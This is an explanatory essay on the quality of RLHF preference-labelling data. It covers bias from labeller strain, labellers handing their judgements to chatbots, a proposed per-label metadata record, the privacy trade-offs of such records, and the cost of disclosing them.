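The survey covers data work in general, including rating search results, so its figures may not hold for people who compare chatbot answers. It also relies on what workers reported and does not measure how many labels were wrong. Still, a hurried worker has a reason to choose the longer or tidier answer without checking it, and that label looks the same as a careful worker's.

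### The labeller's condition while working

The same person might also choose differently when tired or distressed. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that prolonged strain could shift labellers' preferences in a consistent direction. For example, people who spend their days reading about abuse or self-harm might come to prefer replies that offer immediate comfort and unconditional validation.

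Their model of the effect is simple. If $p_0$ is the usual chance of choosing an answer, $f$ is the share of labels that people give under strain, and $\delta$ is how far strain changes the chance, then the share of all labels that favour the answer is

$$\bar{p} = p_0 + f\delta$$

Suppose strain affects 20% of the labels, and in those labels people are 15 percentage points more likely to pick the comforting answer. An even split across all labels would become 53 to 47, and the reward model would score the comforting answer 0.12 higher. In the exact solution to the RLHF objective with $\beta = 0.1$, that difference multiplies the odds of the comforting answer by 3.3, so a model that would have given each answer half the time would give the comforting one 77% of the time.

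Collecting more labels under the same conditions wouldn't help, because the average would still be 53%. If people who work together are affected together, the shift is also harder to measure. In one of the paper's illustrations, 1,000 labellers work in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 between members of a group. Their labels are only as informative as those of about 48 independent people.

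All these figures are illustrative. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose a hypothesis and a plan for testing it, but present no data from preference labellers. Most of the evidence that data work causes psychological strain comes from content moderation and safety labelling, and they acknowledge that there is little direct evidence about people who rank answers.

Labellers may come to prefer validating answers as they see more distressing material. One proposed test is to check whether finished models give extra validation in replies about loneliness or loss but not in replies to neutral questions. Even a clear result would be ambiguous, because a company may have designed its chatbot to comfort lonely people. Checking whether labellers' preferences shift with exposure would be a more direct test, but it requires records that only developers or their vendors have.

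A developer could test whether distressing prompts change labellers' choices by showing the same people the same pairs at the start and end of a shift, with some randomly assigned distressing prompts in between. If choices changed only in that group, the prompts would be the likely cause. Without an experiment, a developer could look for drift in existing labels, but would need to know who gave each label, when, and what that person had seen beforehand. If choices were stable after accounting for the topic, model version and instructions, that would count against the hypothesis.

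### Was the judgement human?

A labeller can also paste both answers into a chatbot and submit its choice. Many Mechanical Turk workers used AI when asked to write summaries. Comparing answers is usually quicker than writing a summary, but checking two long answers about tax law is slow, and a short time limit makes using a chatbot more tempting.

When labellers ask a chatbot which answer is better, one chatbot's choices could look like the agreement of many people. Suppose 100 people compare two answers. Seventy judge for themselves and split evenly, while 30 ask the same chatbot, which picks the longer answer each time. The longer answer wins 65 to 35 only because of the chatbot. Quality checks based on agreement could make this worse, because the 30 would agree with one another perfectly and seem like the most reliable labellers.

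The labels themselves may not reveal that a labeller used a chatbot, since GPT-4-Turbo favoured longer answers about as strongly as MultiPref's non-experts did. A developer could look for implausibly fast choices on long answers, but careless people also choose quickly, and the labelling software does not record whether someone consults a chatbot on a phone.

Asking labellers whether they used AI may work better, as long as they don't lose pay for answering honestly. The question should distinguish using a chatbot to translate a word or find a source, which may improve the label, from asking it which answer is better, which leaves the judgement to the chatbot. The distinction also matters for legal disclosure, since a company that doesn't know its vendor's workers used AI will report their labels as human data.

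### A minimal record

Datasets could fill these gaps by storing a short list of details with every label. The entries below are invented examples for a comparison of two answers about the South African president.

| Field | Example | Question it would help to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Labeller's code | L-0412 | Which labels came from the same person? |
| Recruitment route and wave | Survey platform, second wave | Does a difference come from the people or from how they were recruited? |
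| Time | Shown 14:02:10, answered 14:02:51, third hour of the session | Did choices change during a shift, or after new instructions? |
| Instructions | Version 3: "Choose the answer you prefer" | Whose standard was the labeller applying? |
| Source of the prompt | Written by the labeller | Did the labeller know what the question meant, or have to guess? |
| Source of the candidate answers | Names and versions of both models | Does a behaviour come from the models that wrote the answers? |
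| Raw response | 80 and 60 out of 100 | How strong was the preference, and did other people disagree? |
| AI assistance | Used a chatbot to check a date | Was the judgement the labeller's own? |
| Consent | Training and research; withdrawal possible | May the developer use this label, and can it honour a request to remove it? |

Several fields are worth recording because researchers have already needed them. In Community Alignment, recruitment waves overlapped almost completely with education. In another case, the identity of the models that wrote the answers explained a fault that researchers couldn't trace to particular pairs. The exact instructions would help show which of Coyne's three roles the labellers had.

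The record should keep the raw response even if training uses only a simple pair, because nobody can recover the ratings from the pair. For the same reason, it should keep each person's response when several people judge a pair. Xu and colleagues recommend releasing these individual responses so that others can study disagreement.

Age, gender and ethnicity aren't on the list, because they make people easier to identify and, in Orlikowski and colleagues' tests, did not improve predictions that already used a labeller's code. A project that needs them to check or reweight its sample can keep them in a separate table, linked to the labels by the code.

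### Privacy

Replacing labellers' names with codes gives them limited protection. If a dataset sorts 2,000 labellers by six age bands, three genders, five levels of education and six ethnic groups, there are 540 possible combinations, or an average of about four people for each. Because people aren't spread evenly, some will be the only person with their combination. Adding 20 countries makes 10,800 combinations, far more than the number of labellers.

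The code also links everything a person wrote. One prompt might mention an employer, another a town and a third an illness, and together these might identify the writer. The risk is greater in a small community. If a dataset names a support group with 30 active members and gives the exact time of each vote, another member might remember who was online and work out who voted.

When contractors judge other people's prompts, the record also affects the prompt writers' privacy. Cox reports that some users asked ChatGPT to keep their conversations private, apparently without expecting a person to read them. OpenAI removes usernames and filters the text for personal information, but acknowledges the filter can miss unusual identifiers. The consent field should therefore cover both the labeller and the person who wrote the prompt.

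Developers can reduce these risks, although each measure makes some questions harder to answer:

| Measure | What it still allows | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a group tag instead of a personal code | Reweighting and comparisons between groups | Finding one person's labels, or seeing whether a few people dominate a group |
| Merge groups below a minimum size | Comparisons between larger groups | Studying the small communities whose preferences are easiest to overlook |
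| Give each person a new code after every two labels | Measuring how consistently people choose | Learning an individual's preferences or judging an account by its history |
| Replace the clock time with the week and hours into the session | Checking for recruitment waves and drift during a shift | Matching labels to an event on a particular day |
| Let approved researchers analyse the full record on the developer's computers | Most analyses | Checks by anyone without approval |

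The third measure links labels only in pairs, which is just enough for Shirali and colleagues' partial correction to DPO. Someone who gave 200 labels would appear in the public data as 100 people with two labels each. The developer could privately keep the permanent codes, which it would need to remove a dishonest labeller's work or honour a withdrawal.

For a community where membership is itself sensitive, such as people with eating disorders, even a group tag may reveal too much. A project could ask members which fields they are willing to share, and publish only the overall results if they prefer. This protects the members, but outsiders have to trust the project's account of what the members wanted.

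### Cost and secrecy

At 500 bytes per label, the records for a million labels would take up only half a gigabyte. A platform that pays by the task must already know who did each task, so recording several of the fields may only require the vendor to pass them on and whoever combines the labels to keep them.

Collecting more judgements costs money. Having five people label every pair instead of one multiplies the wage bill by five. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that preserving variety among labellers adds financial and computing costs. It is cheaper to use several labellers for only a sample of the pairs. If five people labelled each pair in a 5% sample and one person labelled each of the rest, the project would pay for 20% more labels and could still estimate how often people disagree.

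A company with commercial reasons not to publish its records about labellers can still keep them privately. It can use them to remove a bad batch of labels, check for drift and test whether a group's labels caused a fault. Outsiders can't verify this work, but they could learn a good deal from a published summary of how many people gave labels, which countries they were in, how they were recruited, what they were paid and what instructions they were given.

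Some of these details are more sensitive than others. A vendor's name could help a competitor hire the same specialists, and the exact mixture of data could reveal how a company trains its models. A competitor would probably gain little from knowing that 40% of the labellers live in one country. OpenAI published its labellers' demographics and its full instructions in 2022, when its method was still fairly new.

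The European Commission can revise its template in light of experience. It could ask for these totals in the section that already covers commissioned human labels, without requiring companies to publish any individual labeller's record.
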